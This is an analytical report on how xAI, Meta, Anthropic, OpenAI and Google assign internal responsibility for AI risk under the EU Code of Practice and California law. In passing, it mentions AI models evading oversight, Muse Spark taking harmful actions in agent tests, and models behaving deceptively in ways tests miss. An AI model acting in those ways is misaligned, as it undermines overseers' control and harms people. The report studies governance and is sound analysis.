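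xAI has rewritten the framework twice. xAI (2025) issued the first new version on 30 December to comply with California's SB 53. It made risk owners responsible for periodic audits of whether xAI was following the framework, and for watching for critical incidents. This was a real addition, though a weak form of assurance, because the risk owners would be auditing their own work. xAI also promised to check for risks such as models evading oversight before using them widely inside the company.

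The second rewrite took effect on 30 June 2026, about a month before the AI Office could issue fines. This time xAI (2026) cited the Code's Safety and Security chapter in footnotes. The framework now covers harmful manipulation, and xAI commits to a full assessment of systemic risk at least once a year. xAI also removed the sentence about benefits outweighing risks, and it commits to develop, release or use a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable, with a safety margin.

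The Code clearly influenced these rules, but the section on governance is one short paragraph. xAI says it has internal structures designed to meet legal requirements, and that legal and compliance reviews check whether its risk management functions follow the framework. It doesn't identify a board, a committee or an executive. The framework still mentions risk owners without naming them, but now only in the part on incidents.

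The June version also omits the earlier line about risk owners carrying out audits, the promise that staff can report breaches of the framework anonymously without retaliation, and the two numerical limits. It lists "employee escalation" as one way xAI might learn about an incident, which is a much smaller commitment than the promise of protected reporting. xAI now refers to risk tiers for each type of risk but doesn't describe them.

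xAI may have kept all of this in the confidential version it owes the AI Office. Deleting a promise from a public document also doesn't prove that the company stopped keeping it. But employees who want to challenge a launch now have less to quote, and outsiders have fewer numbers to check.

The June framework applies to xAI LLC and doesn't mention SpaceX, the rocket company that xAI has merged into, so it is unclear whether SpaceX's directors oversee risks from xAI's Grok models or whether anyone at the parent company can stop a release. xAI doesn't identify its EU provider either.

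### Meta names its decision-makers

Meta wrote its first framework to fulfil safety commitments it had signed in May 2024, according to its introduction to version 1.1. That version is dated 14 July 2025, four days after the Code came out and four days before Meta refused to sign it. Under version 1.1, a "leadership team" would approve a model, ask for more testing or halt its release. The Future of Life Institute couldn't tell who was on the team, and found no audit function or channel for staff to report problems.

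On 7 April 2026 Meta replaced this document with Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which is much clearer about who does what:

- The Chief AI Officer oversees the whole process of testing models and adding safeguards, and approves releases.
- The Director of Alignment and Risk carries out the risk assessments and is responsible for the reports on each model. The Director reports to the Chief AI Officer.
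- An unnamed "internal governance function" periodically reviews risk management and checks that product teams comply.
- The board of directors oversees product and regulatory compliance.

The Chief AI Officer and the Director together assign each model a risk level before Meta adds safeguards. The framework is inconsistent about who then approves a release. One passage lets the Chief AI Officer "or" the Director do so, while another requires the Chief AI Officer's approval. Under either passage, the Chief AI Officer could approve a model over the Director's objection, and Meta doesn't promise to tell the board if that happens.

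Meta's Chief AI Officer, Alexandr Wang, also leads its push to build more capable models (Weiss, 2026, *Meta releases latest update of AI model Muse Spark*). Under the Code's model arrangement, he could own the risk but not monitor it, and a Director under him probably couldn't monitor it either. The internal governance function might qualify, but Meta doesn't say who runs it.

Meta also requires the Chief AI Officer to give the Director enough people, money and computing power for state-of-the-art risk work. This closely matches Measure 8.2 and has the same weakness, because Meta gives no figures and the Chief AI Officer, whose launches the Director assesses, decides whether the Director has enough.

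Staff reporting has a similar problem. In April 2026 Meta was still developing a procedure for reporting breaches of the framework, with anonymity on request and protection from retaliation. The reports would go to the internal governance function, the Chief AI Officer and the Director. An employee who thought the Chief AI Officer had wrongly approved a model would therefore be reporting it to him, among others. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, such reports also went to the board.

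### From "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations"

Meta's new decision-makers have looser rules in one respect. According to the change log, the instruction for a model at the "critical" level changed from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations", and the instruction for a "high" model changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". Meta can now proceed at every level if it shows that safeguards reduce the risk enough.

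Meta also lowered the threshold for counting a model as dangerous. The main test used to be whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, and is now whether it would "substantially contribute" to one. More models should reach the upper levels, but the consequences of reaching them are now milder. In its announcement, *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), Meta called the update more rigorous and didn't mention that it had removed "Stop".

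Muse Spark was the first model to go through the new process. Meta launched it on 8 April, one day after the date on the framework. Fortune (2026) reported that Meta had spent the previous nine months rebuilding the technology behind its models. Meta rated the model "high" for chemical and biological risks before safeguards. After adding safeguards, including systems that refuse dangerous requests, it rated the remaining risk "moderate or lower" and released the model.

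Under the old label, Meta was not to release a "high" model. The timing of the change looks bad but isn't good evidence that Meta changed the rule to launch Muse Spark. The threshold for "high" changed at the same time, so the model might not have reached that level under the old test.

### Who signed off Muse Spark

Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* identifies the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk as the key decision-makers on the model's risk level. They worked with the legal, policy, risk and compliance teams, and the review ended with a sign-off on the risk ratings. None of the full signatories' frameworks gives this kind of account for a particular model, though their model reports may. Meta describes agreement on the ratings and on how widely to deploy the model, but doesn't say who gave the final approval or whether anyone objected.

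Meta dated the report 28 April, 14 business days after the launch and just within the Code's limit for a late Model Report. Meta had made no commitments under the Code, however, and unlike a signatory, it did not have to send the AI Office an interim report.

A named approver is not much of a safeguard if the criteria allow almost any model to pass. In tests of models acting as agents, Meta's Muse Spark took harmful actions 47.7% of the time, while OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored zero. Meta's framework gives 50% as an example of an acceptable limit on this test for models with certain abilities, and it accepts a score of 40% on MASK. These limits are about as generous as xAI's were.

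Meta released Muse Spark 1.1 on 9 July, this time publishing its report the same day. Outside developers could also use the new version and connect it to their own tools. Before accounting for safeguards, Meta rated the model "high" for chemical and biological risks and couldn't rule out "high" for cyber offence. The rate of harmful actions had fallen sharply, to 1.1%.

The account of governance got worse, however. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) covers governance in a single paragraph that refers to the framework's decision-making process and names no office. Yet the framework commits Meta to detailing in each report the internal process that recommended the model for release. The Chief AI Officer and the Director may have reviewed this release as they reviewed the first one, but the public record doesn't show that they did.

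### Meta's route to Article 55

Because Meta didn't sign the Code, it has to show in its own way that it meets Article 55. Its framework doesn't mention the EU or include the gap analysis that the Commission suggested to non-signatories, though Meta may have sent the AI Office one privately. An outsider can make a rough version from its public commitments:

| Article 55 duty | What Meta commits to or describes | What is missing |
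|---|---|---|
| Evaluate models, including adversarial testing | Automated tests, human testing and deliberate attacks, usually on a version without safeguards | Outside experts take part only "where appropriate" |
| Assess and reduce systemic risks | Risk levels for chemical and biological weapons, cyber offence and loss of control | Harmful manipulation; radiological and nuclear risks get further research but no levels |
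| Report serious incidents | A company-wide incident programme that reports critical incidents "as appropriate" | Deadlines, and who writes to the AI Office |
| Protect the model and its infrastructure | An inventory of model weights, limits on access, and monitoring for theft | Independent checks of whether these controls work |

Meta's written framework covers most of what Article 55 requires and is strongest on testing, but its definition of a "frontier" model could leave some models out. The framework applies to any model trained with at least 10^26 floating-point operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Below that, it covers only models likely to be unusually capable in one of Meta's risk areas. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations that was no more capable than Meta's existing ones could fall outside the framework and still be presumed to pose systemic risk in the EU. Meta would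 then have to cover that model through another process or successfully rebut the presumption.

### Does the expected pattern appear?

The table below applies the checklist to the latest framework from each company.

| | xAI, June 2026 | Meta, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Absent | Named: board of directors, for product and regulatory compliance in general |
| Ownership | Vague: unnamed "risk owners" | Named: Chief AI Officer, with the Director of Alignment and Risk |
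| Support and monitoring | Vague: legal and compliance reviews | Vague: an "internal governance function", and a Director who reports to the risk owner |
| Assurance | Absent: outside checks on security only | Absent: periodic internal reviews, but no audit role that reports to the board |
| Resources | Nothing stated | A duty to provide enough, without figures |
| Power to stop a release | A rule that risk must be acceptable, with no named decision-maker | The Chief AI Officer can refuse; the Director has no clear veto |

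Companies that signed more of the code are not consistently clearer about their internal arrangements. Meta is clearer than xAI on oversight, ownership, resources and release decisions, and clearer than Google, a full signatory, about who approves a launch. On ownership it is close to Anthropic. xAI's public document most resembles Google's, with firm rules about acceptable risk but no one named to apply them. Meta, xAI and Google have not publicly assigned responsibility for assurance.

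xAI is the more useful of the two cases. Eleven months after signing, it had changed its list of risks and its release rule to fit the Code, but it had published less about its internal arrangements than it did before. This is fairly good evidence that a signature can change what a company writes about risk without producing a visible risk role.

Meta's case is harder to interpret because the company was always subject to European rules. Some of Meta's 2026 wording is close to the Code's. The company reviews its framework at least every 12 months for both "adequacy" and "adherence", and the two decision-makers must "confirm" each update. The Code could therefore have influenced Meta even though Meta did not sign it, and comparing Meta with xAI tests the effect of signing, not of EU law.

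There are other explanations for Meta's changes. American state laws were pushing developers in the same direction. Meta had also invested $14.3 billion in the data company Scale AI. *The Future of Meta Superintelligence* (Kan, Martin-Prin and colleagues, 2026) describes the investment as a way to hire Wang and the best people from his safety and evaluation team. A company that hires experienced model testers might well write a better testing policy even without EU pressure.

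The comparison is also weak because it covers only two companies, which differ in size, ownership and how they release models. Public documents may also favour Meta for a reason unrelated to safety. xAI can use a confidential Framework to tell the AI Office how it allocates roles, while Meta has no such channel under the Code and so has more reason to make its case in public. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has said that the company delayed a Muse model over safety concerns, but the delay is evidence of the Director's power only if the Director could have forced it.

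## Which roles existed before the Code, and which other laws ask for them

Meta rewrote its framework in 2026 without ever signing the Code, so a new risk role at an American company is not by itself evidence that the EU created it. Three questions help to narrow down the cause of a particular role:

- Did it exist before the Commission published the Code in July 2025?
- Does the company's own document give the EU as a reason for it?
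- Does another law require the same thing?

If a role first appeared after July 2025, in a document that cites the EU, and no other law requires it, European rules very probably caused it. The Code can't have created a role that dates from 2023, although it might have kept that role alive or expanded it. The company's stated reason is the weakest evidence, because an American company has reason to credit California law while the White House is attacking European regulation, and to credit EU rules when talking to European customers.

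### Company practice before the Code

Stelling, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, compared each safety and security measure in the Code's third draft with safety frameworks, model cards and other documents already published by more than a dozen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. For most of the measures, they found relevant passages from at least five companies.

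This supports the view that the Code mostly records existing practice. But the excerpts show only what companies wrote, and the study doesn't assess whether any of them complied. "Relevant" is also a loose standard. A promise to have outsiders audit security controls is relevant to a measure on assurance, but it commits a company to much less than having an auditor report to the board on how the company handles systemic risk.

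The overall count also hides differences between roles. The tables in Future of Life Institute (2025) show that Anthropic and OpenAI already had people to decide on releases and oversee those decisions, but their audits mostly covered security. Anthropic's one practice closer to assurance was a promise to commission an outside review, about once a year, of whether it had kept its procedural commitments.

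Part of the "healthy risk culture" that the Code asks for was already in place too. OpenAI's employees could read summaries of the Safety Advisory Group's test results and recommendations, within confidentiality limits. They could also report suspected breaches of the policy, and OpenAI committed to tracking and investigating each report. The institute found no reporting channel in Google's framework or Meta's.

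Lobbying over the third draft suggests that companies expected little trouble from its rules on roles. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, an unsigned industry submission in the German parliament's lobbying register, objects to many of the draft's measures. It asks for optional outside testing, fewer rules about testers' qualifications, no reporting of near misses, and the removal of harmful manipulation from the main list of risks. It does not object to allocating responsibility for risk. Companies may already have had the roles, or they may have expected to meet the requirement with a few job titles.

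### From the third draft to the final text

The reliability of the study's baseline depends on how closely the draft matches the Code that companies signed. The Code's independent chairs presented the third draft on 11 March 2025, four months before the final version. It had 18 commitments, two for all providers and 16 for models with systemic risk, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025). The final Code has 12 commitments.

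| Subject | Third draft, March 2025 | Final Code, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility for systemic risk | Commitment II.10: define and allocate responsibilities at all levels, provide resources, promote a healthy risk culture | Commitment 8, with the same three parts |
| Retaliation against staff | Commitment II.13: no retaliation against workers who inform the AI Office or national authorities | One of seven examples of a healthy risk culture |
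| Outside assessors | Commitment II.11: required before release unless the model is safe enough | Part of the rules on testing |
| Checking the company's own framework | Commitment II.9 | Part of the rules on the Safety and Security Framework |

The basic duty to allocate responsibility hardly changed, so the comparison with the draft is a fair guide for that commitment. The biggest loss was in protection for employees. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2025) would have required signatories to promise not to retaliate and to tell workers every year about any AI Office mailbox for reports. The final text covers more kinds of disclosure but lists non-retaliation only as an indicator of good culture.

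### Offices that date from before July 2025

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic publishes its first Responsible Scaling Policy, with a Responsible Scaling Officer |
| December 2023 | OpenAI publishes its first Preparedness Framework, with a Safety Advisory Group |
| May 2024 | Companies sign the Seoul commitments; Google DeepMind publishes its first Frontier Safety Framework |
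| September 2024 | Drafting of the Code begins, after a consultation that opened in July |
| October 2024 | Anthropic expands the Responsible Scaling Officer's duties |
| February 2025 | Google names three councils in version 2.0 of its framework; Microsoft and Amazon publish frameworks and xAI a draft |
| April 2025 | OpenAI revises its Preparedness Framework |
| July 2025 | The Commission publishes the Code |
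| December 2025 | Anthropic publishes its Frontier Compliance Framework |
| January 2026 | California's SB 53 takes effect |
| February 2026 | Anthropic drops its unilateral commitment to pause |
| May 2026 | OpenAI publicly assigns EU risk oversight to its Irish board |

Anthropic and OpenAI set up their main risk offices before drafting of the Code began, so neither the Code nor its drafts can have led to them. Google's councils are less clear-cut because Google named them in February 2025, about two months after the Code's second draft, and its lawyers could have had the draft in mind. The councils could also have existed for years before Google named them publicly.

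The Seoul commitments are a likelier cause of the frameworks published that February. At a summit in South Korea in May 2024, sixteen AI companies, including all eight American and European developers discussed here, promised to publish a framework for managing severe risks before the next summit. That summit took place in Paris in February 2025, and Google, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI all published a framework or a draft that month. The companies had also promised to assign roles, responsibilities and enough resources to keep their commitments. This promise is close to what Measures 8.1 and 8.2 of the Code require, but it lacks the Code's four separate responsibilities.

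OpenAI's account fits this order of events. When it announced in July 2025 that it would sign the Code, in an update to *A Primer on the EU AI Act* (2024), OpenAI described its April revision as part of a commitment to keep reviewing its "internal accountability and governance frameworks". The Seoul text uses very similar words.

No regulator enforced the Seoul commitments, and some companies fell behind on them as a result. Mistral made the same promise as the others but still had no full public framework in July 2026, and xAI finished its own about three months late. If the Code adds anything to the Seoul commitments, it may be mainly at companies that were slow to keep them.

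### California, New York and Illinois

SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. Anthropic, which supported the law, says it also covers incident reporting and whistleblower protection, and leaves developers flexibility in how they carry out their safety measures. The framework must also describe the company's internal governance practices, but the law does not specify a risk owner, an independent monitor or a head of audit.

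This may explain why some companies' accounts of governance are so thin. OpenAI writes that it maintains internal governance practices designed to meet applicable laws and to "ensure implementation of the processes in this Framework". That is almost the wording of California's law, and xAI's June 2026 paragraph on governance is similar. Such a sentence plausibly satisfies that law, but the Code requires a company to assign four specific responsibilities.

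New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, as Mondaq reported in April 2026. Anthropic groups it with SB 53 and the EU's codes of practice as rules that have begun to require published safety frameworks. Because the Act takes effect in 2027, it is unlikely to explain anything companies had set up by the summer of 2026, unless they were preparing early.

Illinois's SB 315 is a law on audits, the weakest part of nearly every company's public compliance arrangements. If a company now hires an outside auditor for its risk management, the Illinois law is at least as plausible a cause as the Code. So is the White House accord of September 2026, in which several of these companies promised to use outside auditors. An outsider could have attributed an audit post created in autumn 2025 to the Code with some confidence, but that is much harder for one created in late 2026.

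### Why the overlap is so large

The European and Californian rules are similar enough that one document can serve both. METR (2025) based its example framework primarily on the Code, and secondarily on SB 53 and the common elements of companies' existing policies. A company that writes its framework this way has no practical need to record which law led to which paragraph.

The rules also share a source in companies' own voluntary policies. Anthropic argues that its 2023 policy encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar frameworks, and that the principles behind them then informed SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's codes. Anthropic has an interest in this version of events, but the dates support it. Companies wrote policies, legislators and drafters borrowed from them, and companies then rewrote their policies to meet the rules. A close match between a company's document and the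 Code can therefore mean that the Code influenced the company, the company influenced the Code, or both.

The Code's vocabulary partly reflects what companies already do. Its glossary defines a "best practice" as one "accepted amongst providers" of models with systemic risk. The Code also requires the "state of the art" for several key duties, but The Future Society's *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* (2026) points out that neither the Act nor the Code settles what qualifies or who should decide. The paper argues for a continuing process driven by a wider community of experts. Without one, companies' current practices are likely to set the standard, and the requirement would then create few new roles.

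### Anthropic cited California, and OpenAI cited both

Anthropic announced its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025, thirteen days before SB 53 took effect. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) called Anthropic the first major AI company to detail its plans for complying with the law. The announcement didn't mention the EU, although the AI Act's duties had applied for more than four months. In February 2026, Anthropic listed the EU's codes among the requirements it addresses through public documents, including this framework.

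A reader who had only the December announcement would have credited California with the whole document. This may be because SB 53 requires companies to publish the full framework, with some redactions, while the Code requires at most a public summary. Public documents therefore probably overstate California's influence and understate the EU's, and a role that Anthropic created for the Code might appear only in the copy held in Brussels.

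OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework is easier to divide up, because it names both laws and often shows which one a passage is meant to meet. Its definition of severe harm includes a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, which are California's figures. Its risk categories include harmful manipulation, which is on the Code's list. Some of its promises apply only to models covered by the AI Act. For these models, OpenAI promises to update its Model Report if the case for accepting the risks has been materially undermined, and to decide every six months whether the most capable ones need an updated report, with three exceptions that closely follow the Code's.

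Someone at OpenAI has to make that decision every six months, which is a small amount of work. The decision is better evidence of the EU's influence than most of the job titles in the document, because a company is unlikely to have come up with those three exceptions on its own.

### Three roles put to the questions

The Irish board's oversight of systemic risk is the strongest example of a role that OpenAI created because of the EU. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework gave oversight to the OpenAI board's Safety and Security Committee, and the Future of Life Institute's tables from that November list no Irish body. OpenAI publicly gave the Irish board this role in May 2026 and limited it to "EU purposes". California's law can't be the reason, because OpenAI gave its Californian duties to a different company, OpenAI OpCo LLC.

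The EU's effect here is still modest. An Irish company has directors anyway, so OpenAI gave a new duty to an existing board instead of creating a new body, which was probably the simplest way to meet the Code's oversight requirement. Everything OpenAI has published is consistent with either a new agenda item at a directors' meeting in Dublin or a board that examines every major release.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is nearly the opposite case. The office dates from 2023, and Anthropic expanded its duties in October 2024, when drafting of the Code had barely started. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), which took effect in April, the officer approves relevant development and release decisions, reviews major contracts, checks whether there are enough resources, and rules on how to interpret the policy. Anthropic sets out its legal duties in a separate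 document, and SB 53 doesn't require such an officer. The Code may have given Anthropic another reason to keep the post, but there is no sign that the Code created or enlarged it.

The changes to the officer's reporting channel are harder to explain. By April 2026, staff had to have a choice of recipients, including an executive who doesn't report to the officer, and at least one board member would receive any complaint about the officer's own conduct. This is more careful than the May 2025 version. It came after both the Code and SB 53, which each deal with whistleblowers, but it could also have come from ordinary experience of running the channel. The public evidence doesn't show which of these caused it.

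Google named an AGI Safety Council in its safety framework in February 2025, before the Code was published. No law requires a council of this kind, and Google did not cite the EU as a reason for it. The name had apparently gone from the framework by that September, about two months after Google signed the Code.

| Role or duty | Before July 2025? | EU given as a reason? | Required by another law? | Likely cause |
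|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Irish board's risk oversight | No, though the board itself is not new | Yes | No | EU |
| OpenAI: plan to remedy breaches of its framework | Not in its public policy | Yes, for the Code only | Not cited | EU |
| Anthropic: Responsible Scaling Officer | Yes, since 2023 | No | No | Anthropic's own policy |
| Anthropic: AI Compliance Officer in Dublin | Probably not | Yes, with similar laws elsewhere | Partly | EU first, other laws second |
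| Google: AGI Safety Council | Yes, publicly since February 2025 | No | No | Google's own policy, possibly with Seoul |

The EU has most clearly affected compliance work and the Irish subsidiaries of American companies. The companies themselves created the offices most closely involved in release decisions, and they did so before the Code existed.

These questions are better for finding additions than losses. The answers show that Google's council did not result from EU rules, but they don't reveal that outsiders knew more about it before Google signed the Code than afterwards.

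### Anthropic's dropped pledge

The largest change to any of these companies' policies after July 2025 weakened a safety commitment. Anthropic had promised since 2023 not to train or release models without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. On 24 February 2026, seven months after saying it would sign the Code, it replaced that promise with a narrower one.

Anthropic now commits to delay development and release in two situations involving "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace its whole research staff at competitive cost or double the pace of AI progress. In the first, Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, it has strong evidence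 that every competitor with such a model can make that kind of argument, and it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good. If a single competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, Anthropic promises a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily a delay.

Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. First, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but the tests couldn't show that the risk was high either. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, some of the safeguards for more capable models might be impossible for one company to implement alone, including security strong enough to stop the most capable state hackers, which a RAND report describes as "currently not possible". Anthropic also argued that if careful developers paused alone,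 the least careful ones would set the pace.

The last argument is partly reasonable, but the promise to delay now applies when a delay would set Anthropic back least, because it is either well ahead or surrounded by equally careful competitors. Anthropic has made no firm promise for the situation it considers likely, a close race with less careful companies. Version 3.1 added that Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too, which may be sincere but is hard for anyone to enforce.

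The February rewrite was partly a retreat, but it also introduced the Risk Reports and public goals for Anthropic's safety work. Neither the Code nor SB 53 requires the company to publish that much.

Competition explains Anthropic's change to its voluntary pledge, and a similar change by Meta in April 2026, better than legal rules do. Anthropic had moved its legal duties into a separate document two months before its change, but this is thin evidence that the law made the pledge seem unnecessary. Anthropic did not give that as a reason, and it complained that governments were moving too slowly. Meta replaced "Stop" with "Develop with Mitigations" for its most dangerous models, although it had not signed the Code.

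When Anthropic introduced its compliance framework in December 2025, it praised SB 53 for preventing companies from quietly abandoning their safety practices as competition intensified. Its own change two months later was public and explained at length, so it met that standard. But the episode shows that a law based on disclosure still lets a company weaken a commitment, as long as it does so openly.

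The Code is stricter on this point because Measure 4.2, which requires systemic risks to be acceptable, has no exception for companies whose competitors are less careful. On paper, Anthropic has therefore promised the AI Office something firmer than what it now promises the public. But Anthropic writes the criteria itself and could try to take competitors' behaviour into account there, and it can withdraw from the Code at any time.

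## Whether compliance roles give safety staff more power

A company that tells the AI Office its risks are acceptable needs someone inside who can object when they are not. One argument for rules like the Code is that a legal duty gives that person more power. For this to work, the duty has to give safety staff more people and time, and a reason to object that their colleagues must accept. It has to help the people who test models as well as the lawyers, and it has to change decisions about releases. The evidence for the early steps is reasonable, but the evidence that release decisions change is very limited.

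### Why a legal duty could help

Suppose a tester wants ten more business days to check whether a new model can carry out cyberattacks, and the head of product wants to launch on schedule. Without a legal duty, the tester depends on the head of product's goodwill. Under the Code, the company has to send the AI Office a Model Report describing the testing, and the Safety and Security chapter treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most tests. If the tester has had only ten, the company may have to explain the shortfall to a regulator. The tester can then argue for more time on the grounds that the explanation will look bad, without having to convince anyone that the model is dangerous.

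*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who work on AI in companies. Staff who wanted money or time for work on fairness, transparency or safety often cited regulatory risk to persuade colleagues, and some cited the EU AI Act before it applied. This worked best in companies that already had strong legal and compliance departments. The prospect of regulation also led companies to write policies and create specialised roles before anyone could enforce the rules.

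Of the 161 studies in the review, 106 relied on interviews, with 27 participants on average, and only two ran controlled experiments. They show that staff believe regulation helps them, not that it does. Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft Research, and Microsoft signed the Code, though the review is not flattering to industry.

Money is part of the explanation. One participant interviewed for *Strategies for Increasing Corporate Responsible AI Prioritization* (2024) said that liability running to "billions" made a company take care. The AI Act's maximum fine of 3% of worldwide turnover is large enough to have that effect.

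The Code's duty to provide resources, set out in Measure 8.2, also addresses an existing problem. Deng and colleagues describe responsible-AI teams as severely understaffed, with managers assigning new hires to product and model development instead. Testers often had to work to a product team's schedule, which left time only for superficial checks. A safety lead can now cite the measure in a budget meeting.

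Whether the budget then grows is less certain. Some studies in the review looked at finance, human resources and healthcare, where privacy and anti-discrimination laws already applied. Companies there often made fairness testing a formal requirement but rarely gave staff systematic support or assigned people with the expertise to do it. Measure 8.2 is firmer than those requirements because it covers resources directly, but a company could still meet it with its existing team.

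### The price of a false statement

A researcher who objects that a sentence in a draft framework is untrue now has support from the legal department. In the EU, a misleading answer to a formal request can lead to a fine. California's SB 53 applies more directly to frameworks, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation for a company that breaks its own published framework, according to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*. The law firm ZwillGen also warns developers that misleading disclosures can now bring civil liability.

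The EU can impose larger fines, but California's rule is more useful to an employee in an internal argument, because the employee only has to point to the promise the company broke. Under the EU rules, the Commission would have to connect that broken promise to a breach of the Act.

Companies can also respond to higher penalties for false statements by promising less. If every specific sentence is a possible violation, a cautious lawyer will prefer a vague one, and the short governance paragraphs that Google and xAI published in 2026 are consistent with that advice. Safety staff may then have fewer published promises to hold managers to.

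The confidential reports to the AI Office partly remedy this, because companies have to be more specific in them. Before the Code, such reporting was rare. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave OpenAI's Preparedness Framework only 10% for sharing information with other companies and governments. The framework mentioned governments mainly as sources of advice and didn't specify what OpenAI would tell them. Staff at signatories now know that someone outside the company will read their test results, even if the public won't.

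### Lawyers run the process

The power that compliance roles create may go to lawyers rather than safety staff. If a safety researcher and a lawyer at OpenAI disagree about whether the Frontier Governance Framework needs a stricter rule, the legal team decides.

Lawyers can be useful allies for a safety team. Product managers are used to waiting for legal approval, and few will launch against written legal advice. A safety team that persuades the lawyers may therefore get further than one that argues with the head of product on its own. This fits the finding that regulation helps most in companies with established legal departments.

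But this alliance depends on the law covering the safety team's concerns. If a researcher thinks a model behaves deceptively in ways that current tests miss, but the company has followed its own criteria, a lawyer could correctly advise that the release is compliant. The researcher would then be worse off, because colleagues could treat the legal advice as settling the question.

Lawyers run only part of OpenAI's safety process. OpenAI's job advertisement for a *Program Manager, Safety* places the post in Safety Systems, the team that covers evaluations, safeguards and deployment decisions. The manager would streamline OpenAI's safety review process and combine input from research, product, engineering, legal and policy staff. OpenAI therefore seems to have two processes, one for legal documents under the lawyers and one for safety reviews under Safety Systems, and the second matters more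 for a release.

### Distance from the release decision

OpenAI has given EU oversight to the board of its Irish subsidiary, but people in San Francisco decide when a model is ready. The directors in Dublin may hear about a launch only after everyone else has agreed to it.

The directors have one advantage over an advisory committee, because their company is the legal provider in the EU. They can ask for test results and record objections in the minutes, which the AI Office could later request. OpenAI's executives might then prefer to deal with a concern early. This is plausible, but only if the directors have enough technical help to know what to ask, and OpenAI hasn't disclosed whether they do.

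AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* points out that the AI Act regulates only models placed on the EU market, so it doesn't cover a model that a company trains and uses exclusively for its own research. The Code's rules on internal use help only with models that the company also sells, or plans to sell, in Europe. Safety staff who worry about a model that automates AI research can't rely on the Code if the company never intends to release that model, so their authority still comes mainly from the company's voluntary policy.

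### The legal minimum and the paperwork

A company can end up aiming only for the legal minimum. OpenAI says its Frontier Governance Framework meets "baseline legal requirements", and that the older Preparedness Framework covers cases where its practices go further. This split sensibly keeps OpenAI's own rules from shrinking to what the law demands. But when money is short, a manager can cut voluntary work without the legal consequences of cutting compulsory work. The Preparedness Framework governs releases, so cuts there would do more harm.

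Interviewees in *Strategies for Increasing Corporate Responsible AI Prioritization* disagreed about how regulation affects companies' voluntary work. One said their company already followed much stricter rules than the law required, in case the law changed. Another said unpredictable rules discourage extra effort, because voluntary measures might conflict with the next regulation. A third saw voluntary work as a way to avoid stricter laws. The Code is more predictable than a law that has not been drafted, but the AI Office is still settling what the Code's measures mean.

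The Code's minimum requirements matter most at companies that had little safety work in place. Anthropic and OpenAI had risk offices before the Code, so the danger is that they will do less of the safety work the Code doesn't require. Mistral had published no full safety framework by July 2026, so a compulsory one would be an improvement even if it contained only what the Code requires.

A duty to report can reduce a safety team's testing if the testers also have to write the reports and the company doesn't fund extra staff. As a hypothetical example, suppose a team of 30 testers has 6,600 working days a year in total. Four new Model Reports at 200 days each and eight updates at 50 days each would take 1,200 days, or 18% of the team's time. The company would need about six more people to keep testing at the same level. The real burden is probably lower at companies that already publish long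 system cards, because much of the content is the same.

Staff may also not take the work seriously. *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) describes a research project inside an AI start-up, where staff went through the AI Act's requirements and decided how to carry them out. They prioritized requirements that helped users or their own development work, and treated those about verification as box-ticking. Some requirements were already part of their practice. One start-up is weak evidence about OpenAI or Google, which have far larger legal departments. But verification is most of what the Code adds for companies that already test their models, so this reaction would matter if testers at large developers share it.

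### Who the companies are hiring

Most of the new capacity is going to legal and compliance teams, judging by job advertisements, which are the best public evidence of this.

Anthropic's advertisement for an AI Compliance Officer in Dublin appeared again on 12 August, possibly because the post was still unfilled or because a recruitment site had refreshed the listing. Applicants need experience running compliance programmes in a regulated industry and dealing with regulators, but familiarity with how AI systems are developed is only preferred. Regular reports to the board would give the officer real access, but someone without a technical background would have to rely on the Responsible Scaling team to know which risks are material.

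Anthropic's *Safety & Security Counsel, EMEA* (2026), a job advertised on 23 August, is also based in Dublin. This lawyer would advise on safeguards research, misuse detection, urgent cases and security incidents, which is much closer to daily safety work than a compliance programme. Another Anthropic advertisement is for a regulatory lawyer whose work includes contacts with the AI Office, requests for information and codes of practice. AI rules are only part of that job, which also covers online content laws in Europe, Australia and Asia.

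OpenAI does part of its EU compliance work in San Francisco. Its *Senior Counsel, AI & Product Compliance* role offers $330,000 to $366,000 plus equity for a lawyer there to lead compliance with the EU AI Act, the EU's Digital Services Act, the UK's Online Safety Act and similar laws. The lawyer would design controls and ways to escalate problems so that teams can "move quickly while managing risk responsibly". The role has no stated right to delay a launch, but working in the same city as the product teams may give the lawyer more influence than a compliance officer in Dublin would have.

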